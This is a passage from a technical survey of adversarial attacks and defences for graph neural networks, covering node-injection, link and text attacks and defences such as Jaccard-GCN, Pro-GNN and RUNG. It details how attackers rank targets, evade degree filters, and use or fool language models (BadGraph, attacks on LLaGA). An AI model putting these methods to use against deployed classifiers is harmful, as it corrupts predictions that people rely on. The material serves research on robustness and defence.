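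λ(v) = k₁/√(d(v) · d) + k₂/d(v)

Here d(v) is the number of links of target paper v, d is the number of links each fake paper may have, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The first term is approximately the weight of a new neighbour in a GCN, and the second is its weight in models that take a plain average. A paper with one link scores five times as high as a paper with 25 links on the first term, and 25 times as high on the second. TDGIA then raises the rank of papers that a surrogate GCN still classifies confidently and links the fake papers to the highest-ranked ones.

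The features come next. In these datasets they are real numbers, so the attacker can adjust them by following the gradient. For each target, Zou and colleagues minimise

max(r + ln p, 0)²

where p is the surrogate's probability for the class it originally predicted. The loss reaches zero when p falls to e^−r, which for r = 4 is about 0.02, and from then on the attacker gains nothing by pushing that target further. Like the tanh margin, it keeps the attack from wasting effort on nodes that are already lost. TDGIA adds the fake papers in batches and ranks the targets again after each batch.

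Zou and colleagues tested the attack on the 12 best defences from the competition, and on seven models for each of two other graphs, ogbn-arxiv and a network of Reddit posts. The table gives the models' average accuracy, with more weight on those that resisted best. AFGSM, an earlier injection attack that Zou and colleagues adapted to the same rules, was the strongest alternative on all three graphs.

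| Attack | KDD Cup (%) | Reddit (%) | ogbn-arxiv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 95.6 | 71.3 |
| AFGSM | 64.7 | 93.6 | 67.0 |
| TDGIA | 60.5 | 88.1 | 58.5 |

On the KDD Cup graph, choosing links by TDGIA's ranking nearly doubled the loss of accuracy compared with spreading them evenly or at random. The target model mattered even more. Most of the leading attacks lowered the accuracy of a plain GCN from 68.4% to below 35%, but lowered the weighted average accuracy of the 12 defences by no more than about four points. Many entrants had just added layer normalisation, which rescales each node's numbers to a standard range and so limits the effect of extreme features.

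The 500 fake papers equal only 1% of the number of targets, but each could have up to 100 links on ogbn-arxiv. That allows up to 50,000 false links, more than one per test paper and about 4% of the graph's original edges, so the budget is similar to Metattack's. A paper with 100 links is also conspicuous. Most of the KDD Cup defences filtered out nodes with close to 100 links, and Zou and colleagues limited their fake papers to 88 on that graph to get past the filter. The rules did not require a fake paper to resemble the papers it cited, an omission that researchers took up in 2022.

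### Attack design since 2025

GOttack, which Alom, Ngo and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, returns to targeted changes to existing edges. It selects these edges using graph orbits, which are the positions that nodes occupy in small patterns of links, such as the middle or the end of a chain of three nodes. In the 2026 benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, GOttack was the strongest attack in some settings, but Nettack, by then eight years old, beat it in several others.

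Other recent work measures and explains attacks as well as strengthening them. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measures how much noise altered links introduce, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats attack and defence together.

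## From 2020: attacks on node features, from binary words to raw text

Most of the attacks described so far change edges, but node features are often easier to access, since sellers write their own product descriptions and researchers write their own abstracts. Zügner and colleagues found in 2018 that changing words did less damage than changing edges. Later work studied how far the effect of a changed feature spreads and which nodes are worth altering, and by 2026 several groups were attacking the raw text.

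### How a changed feature spreads

As with Nettack's word changes, the weights in Â² determine how far an edit spreads. If an attacker's edits to node u lower its own lead for the correct class by δ, and the same wrong class stays in second place, the margin of node v falls by

(Â²)ᵥᵤ · δ

An attacker with one target needs only that target's row of Â², but one who wants to damage many predictions uses the columns, because column u lists the effect of node u on every node in the graph.

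If eight papers cite a survey paper and have no other links, then with self-loops the survey has d = 9 and each citing paper has d = 2. In the score of one citing paper, the weight of words falls with distance, from 0.31 for its own words to 0.14 for the survey's and 0.06 for those of another citing paper, two links away.

It also weakens as degree increases. The table varies the number of citing papers and sets δ = 3, which could be five words that each shift the lead by 0.6. All citing papers start with a margin of 0.3.

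| Citing papers | Survey's weight in each | Fall in each margin | Total fall | Citing papers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 10.7 | 0 |

When eight papers cite the survey, editing the survey changes the predicted class of all eight. Editing one of the citing papers would change only that paper's class and perhaps the survey's. When 99 papers cite the survey, the total fall is the largest in the table, but it is divided among so many papers that no prediction changes. The best node to alter is one with many neighbours that depend heavily on it, not necessarily the one with the most neighbours.

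### Choosing nodes without access to the model

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker can alter the features of only a few nodes, so the main decision is which nodes to choose.

Their first answer is a score based on random walks. A walker starts at node v and at each step either stays or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for every option. Let M be the matrix of these probabilities, so that Mᵥᵤ = 1/dᵥ if v and u share an edge or are the same node. The importance of node u for a model with L layers is

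I(u) = Σ (Mᴸ)ᵥᵤ

where the sum runs over all starting nodes v. If one walker starts at every node, I(u) is the expected number that end up at u. In the example with eight citing papers and two steps, the survey scores 2.9 and each citing paper 0.76.

The score uses walks because, under simplifying assumptions about the ReLU, the average gradient of v's output with respect to u's features is proportional to the walk probability. The score therefore approximates what a white-box attacker would calculate from gradients. It works best for models that take a plain average over neighbours. For the standard GCN, it overrates well-connected nodes because (Mᴸ)ᵥᵤ equals (Âᴸ)ᵥᵤ multiplied by √(dᵤ/dᵥ).

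Altering the highest-scoring nodes greatly raised the model's loss but caused few extra misclassifications. Geisler and colleagues later found the same problem in global attacks on links, and the last row of the table above has the same pattern. Two important nodes may also influence the same neighbours, in which case altering the second adds little.

Ma, Ding and Mei corrected for this with a greedy search. For every node, they list the nodes with the most influence on it. They then choose the node that appears on the most lists, cross off the nodes it influences, exclude its neighbours from the candidates, and repeat. This tends to spread the altered nodes across the graph.

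The experiments used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with a GCN and two other types of graph network. The attacker could alter 1% of the nodes, or 27 papers on Cora, but not the best-connected ones, since a real attacker is unlikely to control a celebrity's account. In most tests, choosing nodes by the corrected score caused more misclassifications than choosing them at random, by degree or by PageRank. The attack added the same vector to every chosen node and assumed that the attacker knows from experience which features matter. In the experiments, gradients from a trained model were used in place of that experience, so only the choice of nodes was strictly black-box.

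### A limit on how far features can move the output

For a real GCN with its ReLU, the entries of Â² still limit the effect of a feature change. The ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, and a weight matrix W can lengthen a row of numbers by at most a factor ‖W‖, its spectral norm. If Δxᵤ is the change to node u's features, the change to node v's scores satisfies

‖Δzᵥ‖ ≤ ‖W⁽⁰⁾‖ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ Σ (Â²)ᵥᵤ ‖Δxᵤ‖

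where the sum runs over all nodes u. If no node's features change by more than ε, the changes in all nodes' scores add up to at most ε ‖W⁽⁰⁾‖ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ S, where S is the sum of all the entries of Â².

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (2024), by Yassine Abbahaddou, Ennadir and three others, expresses this kind of limit as a probability. A model is robust at level γ if altering the features within a budget ε has at most a probability γ of moving its output by more than a threshold σ. This probability covers a range of graphs and alterations, so it describes a typical attack rather than the worst one. The budget ε limits the size of numerical changes, whereas Δ counts changes.

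The step to a probability uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds σ with a probability of at most its average divided by σ. For a two-layer GCN this gives a bound of the form

γ = ε ‖W⁽⁰⁾‖ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ S / σ

with S averaged over the graphs. The published bound has the same ingredients for any number of layers, and its graph term adds up the weights along walks through the graph.

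For the survey with three citing papers, S is 3.9. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.23 if the two weight matrices have norms of 3 and 2, and 0.039 if both norms are 1. The operator usually can't choose the graph, and S never exceeds the number of nodes, so the natural way to lower the bound is to reduce the weight norms.

A matrix is orthonormal if its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which makes its norm exactly 1. Shrinking the weights would also lower the bound, but without protecting the predictions. Dividing W⁽¹⁾ by ten makes both the bound and every margin ten times smaller, so each prediction is as easy to flip as before. An orthonormal matrix is more likely to help because it magnifies no direction more than the others, which leaves an attacker no such direction to exploit.

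The resulting model, GCORN (Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network), repeatedly corrects each weight matrix during training, in the simplest version by replacing W with ½W(3I − WᵀW). This changes a stretching factor of 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.995, so a few repetitions are enough to bring it close to 1. In the 2024 experiments, GCORN resisted feature attacks better than the existing defences it was compared with. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, extends the bound to attackers who change features and links together. A low expected vulnerability is still weaker than a certificate, which must hold for the worst alteration within the budget.

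### When a language model supplies the features

A text encoder turns a whole abstract into a vector, so editing one sentence may change every number in that vector. The attacker therefore edits the text, and the encoder computes the new features.

The encoders SBERT and E5-Large are fairly small language models that convert text directly into vectors. TAPE, another encoder, first prompts GPT-3.5 to predict a paper's class and explain the prediction, then fine-tunes a smaller model on the paper's text and the explanation.

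Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight encoders with three graph networks, including the GCN and GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors. They ran six attacks on the links and three on the text. The text attacks introduced typos, replaced words with plausible alternatives, or paraphrased phrases and sentences. In every case they trained the models on the altered data.

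The table compares Metattack with MAYA, the paraphrasing attack. Each cell gives the relative drop in accuracy in per cent, first for links and then for text. A negative value means accuracy rose.

| Features and network | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-products (part) | Tape-arxiv23 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older word features, GCN | 7.9 / 0.6 | 14.0 / 0.8 | 3.3 / 1.4 | 11.6 / 7.9 |
| TAPE, GCN | 4.6 / −1.0 | 8.8 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.2 / 4.2 |
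| E5-Large, GCN | 4.5 / 1.2 | 9.0 / 4.7 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 4.2 / 4.6 |
| Older word features, GraphSAGE | 5.3 / 0.4 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 2.4 | 8.4 / 6.4 |
| TAPE, GraphSAGE | 4.5 / 2.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 5.6 |
| E5-Large, GraphSAGE | 2.6 / −0.4 | 0.2 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.9 / 5.8 |

Ma, Wang and Yan conclude that text attacks are much less effective than attacks on links. This mostly holds for the GCN, but for GraphSAGE with TAPE or E5-Large, the text attack did more damage on three of the four graphs. The two results for TAPE with a GCN on Tape-arxiv23 are identical in both accuracy and relative drop, so one of them may be a copying error.

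The budgets also favoured the attack on links. Metattack changed 20% of the edges, anywhere in the graph. The text attacks altered only the training texts, which belong to 10% of the nodes, and left the texts of all test nodes intact. A small drop here means that a model can learn from some corrupted texts, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform if someone rewrote the text of the node to be classified.

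Better encoders also helped against false links. In one test, Nettack made five changes around each target with more than ten links. On Cora, a GCN with word counts classified 58.2% of the targets correctly, compared with 67.6% for the best encoder. On PubMed, the figures were 70.9% and 84.8%. The encoders' training data may have included the older datasets, which would inflate their results, but they kept an advantage on Tape-arxiv23, a set of papers from 2023 or later. Separately, fine-tuning E5-Large on increasing amounts of the test data raised its accuracy but hardly changed its relative drop under attack.

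Attacking links and text together usually did more damage than attacking links alone. Combining Metattack with typos changed a GCN's accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test. Combining it with paraphrases lowered accuracy by a further 7.6 points on PubMed with E5-Large, but slightly raised it on Cora with TAPE.

### Attacks designed for links and text together

These combinations ran two separate attacks on the same graph. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) introduced a single poisoning attack that adds new nodes and chooses their links and text jointly. In the paper's preliminary tests, text attacks alone typically reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Attacks on links did similar damage only with access to the model's internals or random changes to more than 10% of the links.

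GraphTextack uses an evolutionary search. It starts with random candidates, each of which specifies a new node's links and how to generate its text. It scores them, keeps the best, combines and randomly modifies them, and repeats. A candidate scores higher if it lowers the model's confidence and has a high PageRank, which is close to the random-walk importance of Ma, Ding and Mei. GraphTextack draws each new node's number of links from the graph's degree distribution, so the fake nodes do not stand out, unlike those in the KDD Cup. The attacker must query the model but needs no surrogate. The attack outperformed 12 others on five datasets.

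Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, took a more direct route with BadGraph, an evasion attack that edits existing nodes and does not query the model under attack. A language model does most of the work:

1. A separate graph network produces a vector for every node, and the attacker lists the nodes least similar to the target.
2. The language model picks the target's most closely related neighbour, and the attacker deletes that link.
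3. The language model picks the least related node on the list, and the attacker links the target to it.
4. The language model finds a keyword for the new neighbour's field and rewrites the target's title to include it, keeping some of the original words.

In one example, the target was a paper on separating mixed signals, and the language model chose a paper on genetic programming as the target's false neighbour. The full attack costs about $0.0009 per target. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the full attack and for versions that changed only the text or only the links.

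| Graph and encoder | Network | No attack | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SBERT | GCN | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Cora, SBERT | GraphSAGE | 86.0 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 39.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv, TAPE | GCN | 70.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv, TAPE | GraphSAGE | 80.8 | 52.7 | 80.1 | 31.4 |
| ogbn-products, TAPE | GCN | 89.4 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 75.7 |
| ogbn-products, TAPE | GraphSAGE | 90.2 | 81.1 | 89.6 | 66.3 |

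On Cora, the two partial attacks lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7 and 9 points, while the full attack lowered it by 31. This can happen because some predictions flip only when both changes are made. For example, if a target has a classification margin of 0.5 and each change lowers it by 0.3, neither change is enough alone, but the two together are. Both changes must favour the same wrong class. When Chen, Wang and colleagues took the keyword from a different node than the false neighbour, the GCN's accuracy fell to 64% instead of 56%.

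Some of this loss may come from outdated labels. A paper whose new title is partly about genetic programming may belong in a different class, but the experiment still counts the original label as correct.

### Are links still the weaker point?

BadGraph's tests cover three graphs with three encoders each. Changing the links did more damage to the GCN than changing the text in seven of these nine cases, and both exceptions were on ogbn-products. For GraphSAGE, the text attack did more damage in seven of the nine.

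This is probably because of how each network treats a node's own features. In a GCN, the features of a paper with three links get a weight of only 1/4 in that paper's own update at each layer, so its genuine neighbours outweigh a misleading title. GraphSAGE applies a separate weight matrix to the node's own vector, so that vector does not lose influence as the node gains links. This protects the prediction from false neighbours, and with a good encoder the model can rely heavily on the text. However, the neighbours then do less to correct the prediction when someone has rewritten the text.

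*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, tested 13 models that learn from some graphs and then label a new one without further training. Four of them use a graph network to make the prediction, by comparing a node's vector with descriptions of the classes. These four lost 18.4% of their accuracy on average when the attacker changed links and 8.3% when the attacker changed text. On their own, these results appear to confirm that links are the weaker point for graph networks in general.

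The budgets were again unequal. The attack on links could change up to five links around every target on the small graphs and up to 30 on the densest, while the text attack rewrote the texts of only 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes, 23% on average. If the whole loss fell on the rewritten nodes, the models lost roughly 35% of their correct predictions there, about twice the loss from changed links. Some of the loss probably fell on neighbours instead, which would make 35% too high, but after this adjustment neither kind of attack is clearly stronger. The averages also include a model that classified only 0.27% of one graph correctly before any attack, so its relative drop there means very little. GraphCLIP, the most accurate of the four models, lost 20.9% to changed links and 12.4% to changed text.

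When a language model makes the prediction itself, the result clearly reverses, and changing the text does more harm than changing the links. The other nine models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, all of this type, lost about 3% to changed links and about 20% to changed text, close to the share of texts that the attacker rewrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a written description of each Cora paper and its links. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.0% when only the links changed and to 25.6% when only the text changed. In *TrustGLM*, a subtler attack that replaced a few words with similar ones lowered the accuracy of LLaGA, a language model that receives the graph as a sequence of vectors, from 87.8% to 46.7% on Cora.

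## From 2019: defences that clean the graph, change the averaging or change the training

Defenders could use two features of the first attacks. The attacks mostly linked nodes with little in common, and they exploited the GCN's weighted average over neighbours, which one extreme value can shift a lot. For example, five neighbours with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9 have a mean of −1 but a median of 1.

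A defender can try to find and remove false links, replace the average with something closer to a median, or train the model to depend less on any one link. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences along these lines and found that nearly all had been tested only against attacks that didn't take the defence into account. The accuracies below mostly come from such attacks, and several of these defences did much worse once attackers knew about them.

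### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, looked at which links Nettack changed. For one Cora-ML paper with three links, Nettack deleted the link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with it.

Wu and colleagues' first defence was to let training adjust the weight of every edge. They tried it on a single target, which a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. After Nettack, the GCN gave the wrong class a probability of 0.998. With adjustable edges, it gave the right class a probability of 0.912, and most of the links to papers with no words in common had received low weights. Adjustable edges add many parameters to the model, so they instead deleted the suspicious links before training.

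The resulting defence, Jaccard-GCN, compares the words of the two papers at each end of an edge:

J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ counts the words that both papers contain, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count the words that only one contains. If one paper has 18 words, the other has 20 and they share 4, then J = 4/34, or 0.12. The formula leaves out words that neither paper contains, because any two Cora papers lack most of the 1,433 words in the dictionary. If shared absences counted as agreement, these two papers would score 98%, and two papers of the same lengths with no words in common would score 97%.

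The operator calculates J once for every edge, deletes the edges where J is zero and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. This added 7.5 seconds to training on Cora-ML and 3.8 seconds on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of 40 targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly. JSMA uses the gradient of the class scores to choose changes. IG-JSMA, Wu and colleagues' own attack, averages that gradient over several steps between an absent and a present edge, which makes the attack more reliable for all-or-nothing changes.

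| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, Jaccard-GCN | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, Jaccard-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| JSMA | 0 | 77.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 75 | 2.5 | 80 |

This is a large gain for such a simple rule. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence works whatever the attack, because all four attacks select similar edges. But none of the four was designed to avoid linking papers with no words in common. An attacker who knows the rule can choose false neighbours that share one word with the target, or use one extra change to add such a word. A higher threshold would make this harder but would also remove more genuine links. The similar paper that Nettack disconnected in the example had a J of only 0.113, so a threshold of 0.12 would have deleted that link too.

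### Keeping only the main pattern of links

Jaccard-GCN needs node features, so it can't protect a graph like PolBlogs, which has none. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, looked for signs of an attack in the links themselves. Their defence, presented in 2020 and now usually called SVD-GCN, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

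A = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix of rank 1, and its singular value σᵢ measures how much it contributes. Patterns with large singular values describe broad features of the graph, such as groups of densely linked papers, and those with small ones describe local detail. Entezari and colleagues compared graphs before and after Nettack and found that the large singular values stayed almost the same while the small ones changed. They therefore rebuilt A and X, each from the ten patterns with the largest singular values, and trained the GCN on the result.

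They also argued that the approximation should discard most of an attack if the largest singular value of the attacker's changes is smaller than the graph's tenth singular value. If an attacker changes n of a target's links, the changes form a star around the target, and the star's largest singular value is √n. For a target with four links and a budget of six changes, this is about 2.4. They estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in their three graphs had enough links to break this condition.

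But the same argument applies to a paper's genuine links. Four of them form a star with a singular value of 2, so the approximation keeps them only as far as they follow a broader pattern. This may be why SVD-GCN lost accuracy on clean graphs. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), which presents another defence, also found that SVD-GCN sometimes did poorly without an attack.

Unlike most researchers who proposed defences, Entezari and colleagues also designed an attack on their own. LowBlow takes Nettack's changes and replaces their strongest patterns with those of the original graph, so that the defence's low-rank approximation keeps part of the attack. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly.

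| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, GCN | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Clean, SVD-GCN | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Nettack, GCN | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, SVD-GCN | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| LowBlow, GCN | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LowBlow, SVD-GCN | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

LowBlow roughly halved the accuracy that SVD-GCN had kept under Nettack. Entezari and colleagues still considered their defence sound, because LowBlow failed Nettack's test on the degree distribution. When they allowed only changes that passed the test, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values and the defence worked. They concluded that any unnoticeable attack must leave the graph's main patterns unchanged, but one way of building an attack and one very strict test are weak evidence for such a general claim.

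The low-rank matrix also has a non-zero entry for nearly every pair of nodes. Storing it in full for ogbn-arxiv would take the same 115 GB that made Metattack impractical on that graph.

### Learning the graph and the weights together

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph once, before training, and can't use anything the model learns afterwards. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, combined the two clues and made the cleaning part of training. Their defence, Pro-GNN, treats the graph as something to learn. It replaces A with a matrix S whose entries can take any value from 0 to 1, and looks for the S and the GCN weights θ that minimise

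‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖\* + λ tr(XᵀL̂X) + γ L(θ; S, X)

The five terms have different purposes:

- ‖A − S‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and S, and keeps the learned graph close to the one the operator received.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the entries of S without their signs, and favours a graph with few links.
- ‖S‖\* is the sum of the singular values of S, and favours a graph that a few patterns can describe.
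- tr(XᵀL̂X) is large when linked nodes have different features. It equals ½ Σ Sᵤᵥ ‖xᵤ/√dᵤ − xᵥ/√dᵥ‖², where xᵤ is the feature row of node u and the sum runs over all pairs, so a link between dissimilar papers costs more than one between similar papers.
- L is the ordinary training loss of the GCN on the learned graph.

The numbers α, β, λ and γ control how much each term counts, and the operator has to tune them. Training then alternates between the graph and the weights:

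1. Start with S = A and random weights.
2. Move S a small step along the gradient of the terms that have one, which are all except ‖S‖₁ and ‖S‖\*.
3. Subtract a fixed amount from every singular value of S and set negative results to zero. If the amount is 0.5, the values 8, 3 and 0.4 become 7.5, 2.5 and 0.
4. Shrink every entry of S towards zero in the same way.
5. Make S symmetric and bring its entries back into the range from 0 to 1.
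6. Train the GCN for a few steps on the new S, then return to step 2.

Jin and colleagues tested Metattack against Pro-GNN, the two earlier methods and RGCN, a defence that changes the averaging. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different shares of changed edges. The last row shows results for a network with the same layers that ignores all links.

| Model | Cora, 0% | Cora, 10% | Cora, 25% | Citeseer, 0% | Citeseer, 25% | PubMed, 0% | PubMed, 25% |
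|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5 | 70.4 | 47.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| RGCN | 83.1 | 72.2 | 50.5 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 68.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.1 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 72.1 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| SVD-GCN | 80.6 | 71.5 | 52.1 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 79.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| No links | | | 62.1 | | 63.8 | | 84.1 |

Pro-GNN was clearly the best of these under attack and lost almost no accuracy on clean graphs. With 25% of the edges changed, RGCN, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN were all less accurate than a network that ignored the graph (last row) on all three datasets. With 10% changed on Cora, they were still much more accurate than that network, so they were useful against moderate attacks.

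At the largest budget, much of Pro-GNN's advantage came from the features. Removing the term for similar features reduced its accuracy on Cora from 69.7% to 56.5%, though the version without this term was slightly better when 5% of the edges were changed. Jin and colleagues could use only that version on PolBlogs, which has no features. It classified 93.3% of blogs correctly after Metattack had changed 5% of the edges, compared with 73.1% for the GCN, but it was 2.5 points less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph.

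The main drawback is the amount of computation. S has an entry for every pair of nodes, and step 3 requires a new singular value decomposition each time. The work for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so PubMed, with about eight times as many nodes as the version of Cora in these tests, needs roughly 500 times as much. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues describe training Pro-GNN as very computationally demanding.

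Results for these defences also vary considerably between papers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, reports 72.5% accuracy for Jaccard-GCN on Citeseer when Metattack changed 25% of the edges, compared with 59.9% in the table above. But its figure for the undefended GCN is lower, at 44.3% instead of 56.9%. Different data splits or a different similarity threshold may explain these discrepancies. A gap of a few points between defences from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

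### Giving suspicious neighbours less weight

A defence can also leave the graph as it is and change how much each neighbour counts. *GNNGuard* (2020) does this in every layer. For each edge, it calculates the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current rows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It scales these similarities into weights for the neighbours and removes links with very low weights. In the first layer the rows are the original features, so this is close to Jaccard-GCN. In the second layer they are numbers the network has learned, which may separate the classes better than raw words.

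Removing links during training causes a problem of its own. The network starts from random weights, so an early layer may remove many useful links by accident, and the graph then changes abruptly from one layer to the next. GNNGuard therefore mixes the weight of an edge in layer k with its weight in the layer before:

ω(k) = β ω(k − 1) + (1 − β) α(k)

Here α(k) is the weight based on similarity in layer k alone, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. If an edge had a weight of 0.3 in the first layer, its α is 0 in the second and β is 0.6, its new weight is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the weight falls gradually instead of dropping straight to 0. The method computes one extra similarity per edge in each layer, which is practical on large graphs.

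RGCN, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, represents each node by a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each feature, instead of by a single row of numbers. The first layer learns these distributions from the features, and later layers combine those of neighbouring nodes. Before combining them, RGCN multiplies each mean by e^−σ, where σ is the variance, without comparing the nodes. A feature with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its value, and one with variance 2 keeps only 14%. During training, the model classifies each node from a random sample of its final distribution.

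RGCN is meant to give nodes with contradictory neighbours a high variance, so that they have little effect on others. It isn't obvious why this should happen. The training loss rewards correct labels and contains no information about which nodes an attacker has touched, so a false neighbour whose own links all agree may have a low variance. In Jin and colleagues' tests, RGCN's accuracy stayed within three points of the plain GCN's at every budget on Cora and was lower at every budget on PubMed.

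### From the mean to the median

The mean of a set of values xᵢ is the number x that minimises the sum of squared distances Σ (x − xᵢ)². A value's influence on x grows with its distance from x, which is why a single −9 shifts the mean so much. The median instead minimises Σ |x − xᵢ|, which gives every value equal influence, so a neighbour at −9 has no more effect than one at 0.

A GCN mixes whole rows of numbers, and the median of each column may combine values from different neighbours into a row that resembles none of them. It also uses only the middle values and ignores the rest. Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median in 2021 as a compromise. It first finds the median m of each column, then takes a weighted average of the rows, in which row xᵥ gets a weight proportional to

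exp(−‖xᵥ − m‖ / (T√D))

where D is the length of a row and T is a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature all rows count about equally and the result is the mean. At a low temperature only the rows closest to the median count. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9, the result is 0.16 at T = 10, 0.67 at T = 5 and almost exactly 1 at T = 1. The calculation uses only existing edges, so it suits the large graphs that Geisler and colleagues wanted to protect. In the version that Mujkanovic and colleagues list, Soft-Median-GDC, the operator first connects each node to others several links away, which gives the median more values to work with.

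The median has its own weakness when genuine neighbours differ from one another, because false links shift it slightly and the error grows with their number. If the genuine values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0. Adding two false neighbours at −9 moves it to 0.9, and adding four moves it to 0.8.

RUNG, which Hou, Feng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, removes this bias by using a penalty that stops growing. For a distance y and a threshold κ, the penalty is

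ρ(y) = y − y²/(2κ) if y < κ, and κ/2 otherwise

Close to zero, this is almost the same as the absolute distance. Beyond κ it is flat, so moving x towards a distant value brings no benefit, and that value does not influence x. The table compares the four methods on the same made-up neighbours.

| Neighbours | Mean | Median | Soft Median, T = 1 | RUNG's penalty, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five genuine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
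| Five genuine, two at −9 | −1.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Five genuine, four at −9 | −3.44 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

RUNG applies the penalty to the whole graph at once. An ordinary neural network computes a starting row f₀(u) from each node's own features, and RUNG then looks for rows f(u) that minimise

Σ ρ(‖f(u)/√dᵤ − f(v)/√dᵥ‖) + λ Σ ‖f(u) − f₀(u)‖²

The first sum runs over all edges and draws linked nodes together, and the second runs over all nodes and keeps each one near its starting row. Because ρ is not a square, the solution has no direct formula. RUNG instead computes a series of weighted averages. After each one, it gives an edge of length y the new weight 1/(2y) − 1/(2κ), or zero if y is at least κ. With κ = 3, edges of length 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.33, 0.08 and 0. RUNG effectively removes an edge whose ends are far apart, as Jaccard-GCN does, but it can restore the edge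 in a later round. Each round takes about as much computation as one GCN layer.

No robust average helps once false neighbours outnumber genuine ones. Under Nettack's usual budget of the target's degree plus 2, an attacker can add six false neighbours to a paper with four links, which has only five genuine rows including its own. The attacker can also choose less extreme neighbours. A false neighbour at −1 is 2 away from the genuine value of 1.0, and with κ = 3 it still has a third of the influence it would have on the median. In a sparse graph like Cora, these methods can protect most papers against only one or two false links.

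### Training on altered graphs

In 2018, Dai and colleagues deleted random edges during training, which made their GCN only slightly more robust. GRAND, published in 2020, instead deletes the features of randomly chosen nodes in each training step. It then mixes the remaining features over several rounds, as in X + ÂX + Â²X and so on, and an ordinary neural network classifies each node from the result. GRAND repeats this for several random copies of the data and adds a penalty when the predictions for the same node differ. It was designed mainly to improve accuracy with few labels, but Mujkanovic and colleagues include it among the defences.

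If GRAND deletes the features of half the nodes in each copy of the graph, a given neighbour's features are missing from about half the copies. To give the same answer in all of them, the network has to rely on information that several neighbours share. This works if neighbours are largely interchangeable, as they often are in a citation graph. It helps less when one neighbour holds information that the others lack, or when a poisoning attack has given a paper several false neighbours that share the same misleading information. The extra copies also multiply the computation needed for each training step.

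Random changes are rarely the most harmful ones. In adversarial training, the operator looks for the worst change within the budget and trains on that:

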